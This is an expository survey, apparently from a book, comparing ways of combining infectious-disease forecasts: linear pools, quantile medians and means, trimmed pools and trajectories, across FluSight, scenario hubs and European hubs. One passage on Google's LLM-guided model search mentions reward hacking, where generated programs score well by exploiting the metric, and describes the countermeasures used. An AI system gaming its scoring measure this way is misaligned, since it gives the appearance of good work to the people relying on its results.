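In 2021–22, FluSight switched to forecasting weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza and adopted the COVID-19 hub's 23 quantile levels. Like COVID-19 counts, admissions vary too widely to fit easily into bins. Massachusetts, for example, had 31 in the first week of November 2022 and 769 in the week before Christmas. The new target was hard to forecast at first, and only six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024).

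The CDC could no longer calculate a logarithmic score from quantiles, so it used WIS instead. But WIS is in units of admissions, so large states dominate a national average. If a forecast is twice the true number, the error is 50 admissions in a state that has 50 and 2,000 in a state that has 2,000. The CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* therefore takes the logarithm of the forecasts and outcomes before calculating WIS. Both errors then equal $\ln 2$, or 0.69. To get relative WIS, the CDC divides the geometric mean of a model's scores by the geometric mean of the baseline's.

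The scale matters for combining forecasts as well as for scoring them. If three teams report 50, 100 and 800 admissions at some quantile level, the mean is 317, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 159. The median is 100 on either scale. A linear pool doesn't depend on the scale either, since it averages probabilities.

The CDC's official ensemble is the quantile median of the models that teams have designated for inclusion. FluSight switched from pooled probabilities to a quantile median at the same time as it changed its forecast format and target. Comparing scores from before and after 2021 can't separate the effects of these changes. A fair test would apply several combination rules to the same forecasts.

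### Four ensembles from the same forecasts

Shandross and colleagues ran such a test on the first two seasons of quantile forecasts, using 42 models from 25 teams. The forecasts covered 53 weekly forecast dates, 54 locations and horizons of one to four weeks. The first season's forecasts ran from late January to late June 2022 and came from 25 models. The second season's ran from mid-October 2022 to mid-May 2023 and came from 31 models, including 14 from the first season.

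They removed the hub's own baseline and ensemble, kept only forecasts with all 23 quantiles, and combined these with equal weights in four ways: a quantile mean, a quantile median, and two linear pools, one with normal tails and one with lognormal tails. The table shows average scores over both seasons for every location except the country as a whole, along with scores for the best individual model and the baseline.

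| | WIS | Relative WIS | Mean absolute error | 50% interval coverage | 95% interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries (best single model) | 31.9 | 0.68 | 47.3 | 40% | 85% |
| Linear pool, normal tails | 34.4 | 0.73 | 52.4 | 57% | 96% |
| Linear pool, lognormal tails | 34.4 | 0.73 | 52.4 | 57% | 96% |
| Quantile median | 37.7 | 0.80 | 52.1 | 48% | 81% |
| Quantile mean | 39.5 | 0.84 | 54.6 | 46% | 78% |
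| Baseline | 47.1 | 1.00 | 57.2 | 50% | 78% |

Relative WIS here is the ratio of average scores, calculated without log transformation. The linear pools' WIS was about 9% lower than the quantile median's and 13% lower than the quantile mean's. Their advantage came entirely from the intervals, because the quantile median had a slightly smaller absolute error in the paper's results table. (The closing discussion nevertheless lists absolute error among the measures on which the pools did best.) None of the four ensembles had weights fitted to the outcomes, so none could have benefited from hindsight through its weights.

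### Why the wider forecasts scored better

The individual models were overconfident. Among the ten that submitted at least 80% of the possible forecasts, the 95% intervals covered only 45% to 92% of outcomes. Severe overconfidence favoured the linear pool in the expert panels too.

The pools' 50% intervals were still too wide, covering 57% of outcomes. The quantile median was close to the target there but missed far too often with its 95% intervals. WIS penalized the second error more. Raising a reported quantile $q$ at level $\tau$ by one admission changes its expected pinball loss by about

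$$P(Y<q)-\tau$$

where $Y$ is the outcome. Suppose the misses were split evenly between the two sides. Then about 9.5% of outcomes lay above the upper limit of the quantile median's 95% interval, where 2.5% should have been. Raising that limit by one admission would have reduced the average loss by 0.07. About 21% of outcomes lay above the upper limit of the pool's 50% interval, where 25% should have been, and lowering that limit by one admission would have saved only 0.04. The outer limits were probably also further from where they should have been, because distributions of admissions usually thin out slowly at the top. An interval can therefore be somewhat too wide in the middle of the distribution at little cost.

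The linear pools also benefited from the timing of the 2022–23 season, which had a large peak at an unusual time. The quantile median's intervals were too narrow around that peak, and the linear pools had the best WIS of the four ensembles that season, both one and four weeks ahead. The quantile mean's weakness was its central forecasts, which were less accurate, especially at longer horizons. In California, for example, its forecast from 5 December 2022 showed a steeper rise in admissions than the other ensembles' forecasts did, just as admissions were starting to fall.

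The choice of tail made almost no difference. The average WIS was 34.393 with normal tails and 34.394 with lognormal ones. When teams disagree, even the pool's 99% quantile, the highest the hub scores, usually lies inside the reported range of the teams with the highest forecasts. It also lies far above the lowest teams' forecasts, where both types of tail give those teams almost no probability. The comparison did not include the heavier Cauchy tail, which might have made more difference.

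Shandross and colleagues think the decision to use a linear pool should depend on the purpose of the forecast, since some users need high coverage and others an accurate central forecast. They also warn that the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted influenza in both seasons, and that the pool's wide intervals would probably make forecasts worse in a milder season without rapid changes. In the more stable periods of their data, the quantile mean and median did better than the pools.

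Scoring the forecasts on unlogged counts probably helped the pools as well, because large states in peak weeks contribute most to an average of raw WIS, and the pools were strongest around the peak. Quiet weeks and small states would count for more on the CDC's logarithmic scale, so the pools' lead could be smaller.

### Later seasons with the median

The 2023–24 season was closer to the milder conditions that Shandross and colleagues had in mind. It was moderately severe, with timing and intensity in the range seen before the pandemic. Of the 28 models the CDC evaluated, only UMass-flusion had a better relative WIS than the official ensemble. The ensemble beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, and its score varied less between jurisdictions than any other model's. Its 95% intervals covered more than 90% of outcomes, compared with 81% for the quantile median in the earlier test. The two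 figures are comparable because coverage doesn't depend on whether the scorer takes logarithms, and the difference suggests that a linear pool would have had much less undercoverage to correct.

Even in that season, the ensemble performed worse when the trend changed. Its national 50% intervals missed the increase in November and the decline in January, and coverage across the models was lowest at the peak.

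The same thing happened more severely two years later. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), published on 30 September, covers another moderate season, in which admissions began rising in mid-November and peaked in the week ending 27 December. The official ensemble, still a median, ranked 7th of 39 models and was one of 12 that beat the baseline in all jurisdictions. But nationally, neither its 50% nor its 95% intervals captured the rise in late December or the fall in mid-January.

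A linear pool would have helped only if some teams had forecast these changes. If three of 30 teams had forecast the rise, the pool would have put about a tenth of its probability there, and its 95% interval would have included it. The quantile median would hardly have moved. CDC's published evaluation doesn't compare the two rules, but forecasts for such a comparison exist. Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026), from a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, lists FluSight-lop_norm, FluSight-trained_mean and FluSight-trained_med beside the official ensemble. Judging by their names, these are a linear pool with normal tails and two trained ensembles.

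Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) argue in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* that shared errors are the main reason ensembles do not do better. Modelling teams use similar methods and the same surveillance data, so they tend to make similar errors. Among a set of COVID-19 case models, the average correlation between errors was about 0.60, and it was far higher within clusters of similar models. They recommend that hubs reward teams for adding independent information as well as for accuracy.

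Their numerical example overstates the possible gain, though. They imagine 28 unbiased models, each with an error 5% below the baseline's, and say that with independent errors the average forecast's error would fall to 0.03 of the baseline's. They reach this figure by dividing 0.95 by 28. Averaging divides the variance of the error by 28, but the mean absolute error shrinks only with the square root. For $N$ equally accurate models with normal errors and correlation $\rho$ between each pair,

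$$\text{MAE}_{\text{ensemble}}=\text{MAE}_{\text{model}}\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

This gives 0.18 of the baseline's error if the models' errors are independent, and 0.74 if their correlation is 0.60. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of such models would only lower the ratio to 0.736. So it is still true that once a hub has a few dozen models with strongly correlated errors, adding another like them reduces the error very little.

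### Google's winning entry

Google's model ranked first in the 2025–26 evaluation, as Shamsi reports in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (2026). CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists the company's entry as Google_SAI-FluEns.

The entry came from a project that automates the writing of forecasting models, described in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026). A large language model writes a forecasting program, the system scores it, and the language model writes revised versions. The attempts form a branching tree, and the search continues from the promising branches. The search produced models using a variety of methods for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), and Martinson and colleagues combined these models into an ensemble.

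A search like this can find programs that score well by exploiting a quirk of the measure without forecasting well, which researchers call reward hacking. In retrospective tests, measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this. The system also used an automated judge to check that programs meant to implement a particular epidemiological theory did so.

Google submitted live forecasts every week from November 2025. Its ensembles consistently matched or outperformed the CDC hubs' ensembles for all three diseases. Google Research (2026) had already reported in April that its forecasts were at or near the top of the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19. Reich, who runs those leaderboards, is a consultant on the project and a co-author of the paper, so the CDC's separate evaluation is useful confirmation.

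The official ensemble therefore lost to another ensemble. Google's result is good evidence that combining a varied set of models can work better than taking a median of whatever teams submit, but it doesn't show why. The variety may have mattered most, as Dudley and Eisenberg would expect, or the individual models may have been better. Google could also rerun each of its models on past seasons and drop the bad ones before combining them, whereas a hub has only the forecasts that outside teams submitted at the time.

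### Whether anyone could have picked the winner

Before the 2025–26 season, a hub that chose models by their FluSight record could not have chosen Google's, because the model had no record. An earlier Google study provided some evidence for it, finding that the same approach could match or beat the CDC's COVID-19 ensemble on past data. But many models do well on past data, and COVID-19 is a different disease from flu.

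Choosing the model during the season would have been difficult too. The forecasts in the evaluation began on 22 November, so a hub could not check the first four-week-ahead forecasts until about 20 December, one week before the national peak. A trained ensemble could have given Google more weight later in the winter, but it would have had very little data for setting weights during the late-December rise.

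Choosing among established models is not much easier. CMU-TimeSeries had the best WIS over the first two quantile seasons. In 2024–25, its average WIS was 139.7, almost the same as the official ensemble's 140.8, while the best model, PSI-PROF, scored 128.6, according to Delphi's *season summary 2025*. The Delphi group, which runs CMU-TimeSeries, says it has changed the model several times, so a hub that picked it for its earlier record would have been relying partly on the scores of earlier versions.

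InfluPaint is a more extreme case. It adapts diffusion models, best known for generating images, to forecast the rest of an influenza season from the part already observed. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that it ranked 24th of 27 models on average WIS in 2023–24 and first of 36 in 2024–25, after its developers had improved the algorithm. Weighting models by their 2023–24 scores would have given it little or no weight in 2024–25.

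InfluPaint may not have been the best model of 2024–25. It came first on average WIS, with a score of 97.9, but 11th on relative WIS. Delphi's summary ranks PSI-PROF first on average WIS, so the two average-WIS rankings evidently cover different sets of forecasts. With dozens of models, several plausible scores and a single season of data, luck probably explains part of the top model's lead.

Hines and colleagues looked for more general predictors of accuracy across ten seasons and found that no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones when teams forecast influenza-like illness, but not consistently since the switch to hospital admissions. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, and this association was statistically significant in four seasons. However, Google won in its first year, so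 a hub that relied on experience would have passed it over.

The official ensemble was among the top performers in all ten seasons. Dudley and Eisenberg note that it ranked second in 2021–22 and only fifth of 17 in 2022–23, which they consider disappointing because individual models did better. For a health department choosing a forecast in November, it is more relevant to compare the ensemble with a model the department could have identified by then. Google's entry now has one strong live season, which it did not have in November 2025, but UMass-flusion had a strong season in 2023–24 and did not come first in either ranking of the following season.

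## Scenario modeling hubs: pooling long-range projections

FluSight's teams learn within about a month how good a four-week forecast was. Teams in a hub that looks six months or a year ahead wait much longer, and even then they may not be able to tell. They produce scenario projections, which estimate what would happen under certain conditions, for example if 80% of older people took a booster. A forecast has to account for every possible level of uptake and how likely each one is, whereas a scenario projection assumes a single level, which usually turns out to differ from the real one.

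The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub began in December 2020, when vaccines were about to arrive and nobody knew how many people would take them. Its website lists the extension of vaccination to school-age children in 2021 and the booster recommendations of autumn 2022 among the decisions its projections guided. By June 2024 the hub had completed 18 rounds for COVID-19, four for influenza and one for RSV, according to the *Preface* to a journal supplement about it.

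Almost every round had four scenarios, made by combining two assumptions, each set at two levels. In round 12, during the Omicron wave of January 2022, one assumption was how much the variant raised the risk of infection for people with earlier immunity (50% or 80%). The other was how much less severe it was than Delta (30% or 70%). Four to nine teams per round projected weekly cases, hospitalizations and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks under each scenario, and reported 23 quantiles for every week.

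### Why past scores give little help with weights

A projection can miss because the model was wrong or because the world didn't follow the scenario. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, separate the two. Let $x_i$ be the condition in the scenario and $x^*$ the condition that came about. Let $P^m(y\mid x)$ be model $m$'s projection under condition $x$, and $P^*(y\mid x)$ what would really happen under it. Then

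$$P^m(y\mid x_i)-P^*(y\mid x^*)=\big[P^m(y\mid x_i)-P^*(y\mid x_i)\big]+\big[P^*(y\mid x_i)-P^*(y\mid x^*)\big]$$

The left side is the observed gap between projection and outcome. The first bracket is the model's own error, and the second is the effect of the scenario not coming true. Nobody observes $P^*(y\mid x_i)$, so the gap cannot be split directly into these two parts.

Suppose a scenario assumes 50% booster uptake and a model projects 1,300 hospital admissions. Uptake reaches only 30%, and 1,300 people are admitted. The projection appears accurate, but at 50% uptake only 1,000 people would have been admitted, so the model was 300 too high and the low uptake offset the error. A trained ensemble would give this model more weight because it scored well.

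Other problems make the record even less useful. Variants that no scenario had anticipated overturned key assumptions in seven of the 14 rounds the hub released by November 2022, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Teams also changed their models every round to fit new scenarios, so a good score in one round partly reflected a model that the team had changed by the next.

The hub therefore had to choose a combination rule mostly by argument. Howerton and colleagues recommend basing the choice on a hypothesis about why the models disagree, using quantile averaging if the differences are noise around one truth and the linear pool if the models offer competing accounts of the future. Long-range projections look more like the second case, because teams make different assumptions about immunity and behaviour, and the effects build up over months. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support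 in the face of uncertainty*, an earlier comparison of COVID-19 models, supports this. Variation between models was similar to or greater than the variation within any one of them, and a single model typically captured less than half of the combined uncertainty, measured by the interquartile range.

In the simulated outbreak of Howerton and colleagues, the two averages of total cases were similar when every model allowed for both waning and lasting immunity, instead of two models assuming each. So the choice of average matters less if each team includes the main uncertainties in its own projection.

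A hub can also write an assumption into the scenario so that every team uses the same one, but this doesn't always remove the disagreement. Round 13 fixed the average duration of immunity and the minimum level to which protection would fall. The projections still diverged widely because some models were very sensitive to the exact path of the decline in protection.

### The trimmed linear pool

The hub began with the quantile median. As projections accumulated, its organisers came to see the models as different hypotheses about the future and moved to a linear pool. Loo, Howerton and colleagues (2024), in *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs*, report that the hub released the quantile median in rounds 1 to 4, a trimmed linear pool in rounds 5 to 12 and 17, and an untrimmed one in rounds 13 to 16. The companion influenza hub also switched between trimmed and untrimmed pools.

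Trimming limits the effect of outliers on the linear pool. The hub builds the trimmed pool as follows:

1. Draw each team's CDF by joining its reported quantiles with straight lines. Treat the distribution as ending at the 1% and 99% quantiles, so that no tail has to be invented.
2. At a given number of cases, list the teams' cumulative probabilities.
3. Drop the highest and the lowest.
4. Average the rest with equal weights.
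5. Repeat at every value, then read the 23 quantiles off the resulting curve.

Howerton and colleagues illustrate this with five normally distributed projections. Teams A to D have means of 100, 110, 120 and 130 cases and a standard deviation of 10. Team E has a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 30. The table gives the probability of at most 100, 130 and 150 cases, calculated from the full normal curves.

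| | At most 100 | At most 130 | At most 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0.500 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Team B | 0.159 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| Team C | 0.023 | 0.841 | 0.999 |
| Team D | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.977 |
| Team E | 0.091 | 0.369 | 0.631 |
| Untrimmed pool | 0.155 | 0.737 | 0.921 |
| Trimmed pool | 0.091 | 0.773 | 0.992 |
| Median of the probabilities | 0.091 | 0.841 | 0.999 |

Trimming removes teams A and D at 100 cases, and teams A and E at 130. No team is removed entirely, and the result is still a valid CDF because the probability at each rank, such as the second-lowest, never falls as the number of cases rises.

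The untrimmed pool gives an 8% chance of more than 150 cases, nearly all of it from team E, while the trimmed pool gives 0.8%. Trimming clearly improves the pool if team E's model has a bug, but it removes most of the warning if team E is the only team to have noticed a new variant.

Dropping the highest and lowest probabilities at each value removes a larger share of the forecasts when a hub has fewer teams. With nine teams, seven probabilities remain. With four, only two remain, and their average is the median of the four. In the hub's smallest rounds, the trimmed pool was therefore a vertical median, which is much closer to the quantile median than to a full linear pool.

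Howerton and colleagues tested trimming in their simulated outbreak by adding a fifth model with a much higher transmission rate than the others. For the weekly peak, the trimmed pool beat the untrimmed one on 69% of outcomes, but a quantile average was best more often than either pool. For total cases, the trimmed pool was best on 44% of outcomes, and one of the two pools was best on 70%.

### How the ensembles scored

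Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored the 14 public rounds. To limit the effect of scenarios that didn't come true, they kept only the scenarios closest to what happened and discarded the weeks after an unanticipated variant became dominant. That left 31% of the combinations of scenario and week. They calculated the trimmed pool for every round, including rounds where the hub had originally published something else.

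The trimmed pool had a better relative WIS than both the untrimmed pool and the quantile median. In 42 comparisons with the individual models (three targets in each of 14 rounds), it ranked first 19 times, more than any single model, and in the top three 39 times. Its WIS was between 39% and 58% lower than that of a baseline that held recent levels constant. It was about 1.4 to 2 times that of the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead ensemble, but those forecasts used much later data for most of the period.

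The individual models were badly overconfident. The median model's 95% intervals covered about 40% of outcomes. The trimmed pool was also overconfident, but less so, and its 95% intervals covered 78% to 80% of outcomes, depending on the target.

Bay, St-Onge and colleagues (2024) compare the hub's three ensembles in *Ensemble2*. They merged all four scenarios, taking the median of the scenarios' values at each quantile level, to avoid choosing a plausible one after the fact. They also divided each WIS by the standard deviation of the models' scores that week so that large states would not dominate. The table gives the median of these scaled scores for round 12, across all states and targets.

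| Round 12, four scenarios merged | Rescaled WIS | 50% interval coverage | 95% interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed pool | 0.53 | 60% | 94% |
| Quantile median | 0.55 | 36% | 74% |
| Untrimmed pool | 0.64 | 76% | 99% |
| Best single model | 0.69 | 43% | 86% |

The trimmed pool was far better calibrated than the quantile median but only slightly better on WIS. The median's scores varied more, with the middle half running from 0.34 to 0.98, compared with 0.39 to 0.86 for the trimmed pool. A user who wants to avoid very bad results would prefer the trimmed pool, but one who cares only about the typical score could use either.

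Round 12 was one of the hub's most successful because early data from South Africa had informed its scenarios. But Bay and colleagues found the same order of widths over ten rounds. The quantile median was slightly overconfident, the untrimmed pool was underconfident, and the trimmed pool was generally well calibrated.

Rounds 6 and 7 were exceptions, because all the models underestimated the Delta wave. The range of transmissibility in the scenarios included Delta's actual value, but protection from vaccines waned faster than expected and people changed their behaviour. No averaging method could have produced a wave that none of the models projected.

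### Does the argument about disagreement hold up?

The untrimmed pool was too wide, which suggests that not all the disagreement between teams was real uncertainty about the future. If the disagreement had all been noise, the quantile median should have done best, but it was too narrow. The results fit a mixture of the two, as one would expect from teams that hold different views about immunity and also make ordinary modelling errors. The argument supported a change in the right direction but didn't determine how large it should be, and the hub's choice to trim two values was convenient rather than derived from theory.

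Shandross and colleagues attribute the pool's success to a simpler cause, overconfidence, which was greater in these long-range projections than in short-term forecasts. Widening the combined forecast helps when the individual forecasters are severely overconfident, whatever the reason for their disagreement, as it did in Cooke's expert panels. We can't tell from scores alone whether the hub's models really were rival hypotheses or just individually overconfident.

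The evaluation method may have favoured the pools too. Even the most plausible scenario differs from reality, which adds to the apparent error of every projection. Wider intervals are more likely to contain the observed value despite that error. Howerton and Lessler now recommend scoring only plausible scenarios when nothing better is possible, and interpreting the results with caution. The hub's evaluation shows signs of the problem, since the scenarios and weeks judged plausible had the best scores in only 57% of the combinations of round and target.

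Howerton and Lessler propose two alternatives. Analysts can rerun each model under the conditions that occurred, measure its errors across many places, and use these to estimate what the errors would have been under the original scenarios. This requires teams to rerun their models without using what they have learned since. Analysts can also use differences between states, such as in vaccine uptake, to estimate what would have happened under each scenario, and compare the projections with those estimates. Howerton and Lessler prefer this second method when a good statistical model of the outcomes is available. Either method would give a fairer test of how wide a pooled projection should be if applied to the hub's three ensembles.

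Howerton and colleagues also found that the trimmed pool's median correctly identified only 24% of the periods in which cases, hospitalizations or deaths were increasing. This is partly because the hub combines projections week by week. If one team expects a peak in December, another in January and a third in February, most teams expect a low number in any given week, so the pool's median can stay flat all winter even though every team projects a wave.

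### What week-by-week quantiles leave out

The same loss occurs within a single team's submission. Suppose two models project three weeks of cases, and both give each week a one-in-three chance of 100 cases and a two-in-three chance of 10, so their quantiles are identical in every week. In model 1, a short outbreak is certain and only its timing is unknown, so exactly one of the three weeks has 100 cases. In model 2, either all three weeks have 100 cases or none do.

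| | Highest week | Three-week total |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Always 100 | Always 120 |
| Model 2 | 100 with probability 1/3, otherwise 10 | 300 with probability 1/3, otherwise 30 |

A hospital would prepare very differently for these two futures. The average total is 120 in both models, because averages add up across weeks, but spreads do not. For weekly counts $Y_1,\dots,Y_T$,

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_{t}Y_t\Big)=\sum_t\operatorname{Var}(Y_t)+2\sum_{s<t}\operatorname{Cov}(Y_s,Y_t)$$

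Weekly quantiles contain information about the first sum but not about the covariances. Adding up the quantiles doesn't solve this. The three weekly medians add up to 30 and the three 90% quantiles to 300, but model 1 never produces either total.

A hub can ask teams for quantiles of the cumulative total as a separate target, as the US hub did, but it then has to know in advance which totals people will want. If teams instead submit trajectories (complete simulated paths), anyone can later calculate the peak, its timing or the total over any period.

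### The European comparison of July 2022

The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub, which the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) used for longer-term planning, started in March 2022 and followed the design of the US hub. In mid-2022 it switched from collecting quantiles to collecting trajectories. In *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) used the first round after the switch to find out what information the quantile format had been losing.

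The four scenarios paired an autumn booster campaign, either for people over 60 or for all adults, with either optimistic or pessimistic assumptions about vaccine effectiveness. Each team could submit up to 100 trajectories per target and scenario. The comparison covers cases and deaths in Belgium and the Netherlands over 52 weeks, and cases in Spain over 41 weeks. Five teams took part, with three models for each target, and submitted 5,920 trajectories in total. The researchers reduced each model's trajectories to 23 quantiles per week to compare both formats on the same projections.

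The trajectories made it possible to report the number, size and timing of peaks, which ECDC had asked about. They also showed that the total exceeded the previous year's in 10% of trajectories. The weekly quantiles could not provide meaningful estimates of any of this.

They also built three ensembles: one from all the trajectories together, one by linear pooling of the quantiles, and one from the quantile median. Merging all the trajectories is also a linear pool, and the two pools gave nearly identical weekly results. Converting to quantiles therefore lost almost no information within any one week, but it did lose the connection between weeks.

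The quantile median had about the same centre as the pools but a much lower upper end. For Spain, the top of the 98% interval averaged 173 weekly cases per 100,000 people under the quantile median and 1,016 under the pool of trajectories. With three models, a single model can produce a gap this large. If only one model gives any probability to very high incidence, the pool's 99% quantile is that model's 97% quantile. The quantile median is the middle of the three models' values, so it does not depend on how high the highest one is. Trimming would not have kept the high projections either, because removing the highest and lowest of three probabilities leaves only the median.

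The comparison measured width, not accuracy. In Spain, the trajectories with sustained high incidence over the winter turned out to be wrong, so the pool's extra width covered something that didn't happen. That alone is no argument against the pool, since an event with a 1% chance usually won't happen.

Unlike quantiles, trajectories can also be weighted individually by how closely they match the data. As data arrived, Sherratt and colleagues weighted each trajectory by the inverse of its mean absolute error, regardless of which model or scenario it came from. A trajectory that had missed by an average of 10 cases a week counted twice as much as one that had missed by 20. This partly avoids the problem of scenarios that never come true, because trajectories closer to the data get more weight whatever assumptions produced them.

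Weighting improved accuracy only slightly, with the weighted ensembles having a median WIS of 0.99 relative to the unweighted one. With only a few weeks of data, weighting generally made little difference or made the forecasts worse. For deaths in Belgium, however, the weighted forecasts were better with fewer weeks of data, and worse than the unweighted ensemble with 14 to 26 weeks. The ratio fell to 0.77 with all 31 weeks, but the data ended there, so there were few if any new outcomes on which to test those weights. The method may be more valuable for keeping old projections useful for longer when teams have no time to produce new ones.

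### What trajectories cost

The European scenario hub has collected trajectories since that round, and the shared hub data standard lets any other hub request them. But in 2024, Sherratt and colleagues described weekly quantiles as the most common format for collecting projections from several models.

Storage is a modest obstacle at this scale. The trajectories in the European comparison came to 294,816 numbers, and 23 quantiles for the same models, targets and weeks would have taken 68,724, about a quarter as many. Larger collections also need staff who can manage big data sets, whereas quantiles fit into ordinary spreadsheet files that almost anyone can open. Sherratt and colleagues think this argument is getting weaker, because underinvestment in data systems is a known weakness of outbreak response. Hubs also now share some of the work. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease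 modeling projects with the hubverse* describes common software for processing, scoring and combining submissions, so each new hub doesn't have to write its own.

The greater burden falls on the teams. Simulation models already produce trajectories, but a team that uses quantile regression estimates each week's quantiles directly, so it would have to add a model of how the weeks depend on one another before it had any paths to submit. Teams also need common rules for choosing which runs to send. Some of the European teams had already selected their 100 paths from a larger set, and nobody has established how many are enough. If a team submits only a few paths per model, the quantiles it calculates from all its runs can describe a single week more reliably than those paths.

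## European and German hubs: the same choice with other teams and targets

In the US COVID-19 hub, the median protected the ensemble from faulty submissions, and trained weights improved forecasts of deaths but not of cases. European hubs also had to choose how to combine forecasts, but with fewer teams, different waves and different reporting systems. The organisers of the German and Polish COVID-19 Forecast Hub, one of the first in Europe, committed to a main combination rule before the forecasts came in.

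### The German and Polish study

The organisers of the German and Polish hub registered their evaluation protocol on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts. Because of early results from the US hub, they made the quantile median their main ensemble, and they compared it with a quantile mean and a weighted quantile mean. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) covers ten weeks in autumn 2020, with 13 teams. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022) covers 12 weekly rounds from January to March 2021, with 15 models. The teams reported the same 23 quantile levels as in the US. Both papers focus on forecasts one and two weeks ahead, because case numbers further out depended on restrictions that governments had not yet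 announced.

The weighted mean used inverse-WIS weights. If $S_m$ is team $m$'s average WIS over its recent forecasts, its weight is

$$w_m=\frac{1/S_m}{\sum_j 1/S_j}$$

Teams with average scores of 100, 200 and 400 get weights of 57%, 29% and 14%. Each average covers the six forecasts with known outcomes from the previous three rounds: three made one week ahead, two made two weeks ahead, and one made three weeks ahead.

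Inverse-WIS weighting has no parameter to estimate, so a hub can start using it after three weeks. The US hub's method could fall back to equal weights when past scores were no help, but inverse-WIS weights always follow the scores, even if the differences between them are due to luck. The weights also depend heavily on the longer-range forecasts, which have larger errors. For German cases in autumn 2020, the median ensemble's WIS was 8,094 one week ahead and 25,017 two weeks ahead.

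If a team had not submitted a forecast, the organisers gave it the worst score that any other model received for that target and week, to stop teams from skipping weeks that looked hard to predict. Suppose a team scores 100 on each of five forecasts and misses a sixth, for which the worst score was 700. Its average rises from 100 to 200, which halves its weight relative to the other teams. The rule also penalises teams that miss a week because of a holiday, and it gives new teams the worst scores for weeks before they joined. In the second period, though, nearly all teams submitted every week, so few scores needed filling in.

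The table shows the average WIS of one-week-ahead forecasts. The baseline repeats the last observed value.

| | Median | Mean | Inverse-WIS weights | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German cases, autumn 2020 | 8,094 | 10,677 | 9,358 | 12,998 |
| German deaths, autumn 2020 | 135 | 138 | 114 | 263 |
| Polish cases, autumn 2020 | 8,862 | 8,320 | 8,456 | 18,119 |
| Polish deaths, autumn 2020 | 148 | 163 | 153 | 275 |
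| German cases, early 2021 | 4,660 | 5,277 | 5,294 | 7,953 |
| German deaths, early 2021 | 150 | 152 | 149 | 277 |
| Polish cases, early 2021 | 4,403 | 4,784 | 4,689 | 9,736 |
| Polish deaths, early 2021 | 103 | 114 | 111 | 167 |

With the two-week-ahead forecasts included, the median scored best in nine of 16 comparisons. The weighted mean scored best in four, all for German deaths, and the plain mean in three, all for Polish cases. Bracher and colleagues found no clear ordering of the three rules in the first period and no systematic benefit from weighting in either period. The weights changed a lot from week to week, which the researchers suggest may be because teams kept revising their models.

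The scores do slightly resemble the US pattern, however. The weighted mean beat the plain mean in all eight comparisons for deaths, but in only two of eight for cases. This is weak evidence, since several of the margins are 2% or 3% and the two horizons cover mostly the same weeks. The weighted mean also wasn't always the best choice for deaths, since the unweighted median beat it in every comparison for Polish deaths.

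Picking a single model would have been risky. In autumn 2020, the model Epi1Ger had a WIS of 5,709 for German cases one week ahead, about 30% better than the median ensemble's. In early 2021, its score was 35% worse than the ensemble's for the same target and more than twice as high for German deaths.

None of the three rules made case forecasts reliable at longer range. Across both periods, the median ensemble did not beat the baseline for cases three and four weeks ahead. Its 95% intervals for cases four weeks ahead contained only 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland. For deaths, its coverage stayed close to the target even at four weeks.

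### Oddly shaped medians

With few teams, the median can produce a strange distribution. In the median ensemble's forecasts of Polish cases from 2 November 2020, the 25% and 50% quantiles were almost identical for the next week, as were the 50% and 75% quantiles for the week after. Each forecast therefore put a quarter of its probability into a very narrow range.

An example with three teams shows how this happens.

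| | Level 0.25 | Level 0.5 | Level 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 98 | 100 | 102 |
| Team B | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| Team C | 140 | 150 | 165 |
| Quantile median | 98 | 100 | 130 |
| Quantile mean | 99 | 113 | 132 |

Team A is very confident, and its values are in the middle at the first two levels, so the median has the same narrow gap of two cases. At the third level, team B's value is in the middle, and the gap jumps to 30. The mean spreads the probability more evenly, and Bracher and colleagues consider its shape more realistic. The median's defect may have little effect on WIS, but it could mislead someone who reads the quantiles as a description of the risks.

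In the same study, the mean ensemble was again sensitive to a single outlying model. On 30 November 2020, one of six models predicted a resurgence of deaths in Poland, which pulled the mean ensemble's central forecast noticeably above the median ensemble's.

### The same switch across 32 countries

The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which ECDC funded, absorbed most of the German and Polish project in April 2021. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the hub's first year, from March 2021 to March 2022. The hub collected forecasts from 48 models for 32 countries. Participation was uneven, with up to 15 of the evaluated models forecasting German cases one week ahead but only six forecasting Finnish deaths two weeks ahead.

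The hub started with the quantile mean, which the US hub had already given up. Highly anomalous submissions then made the ensemble's intervals extremely wide, so the organisers switched to the median on 26 July 2021, almost exactly a year after the US hub.

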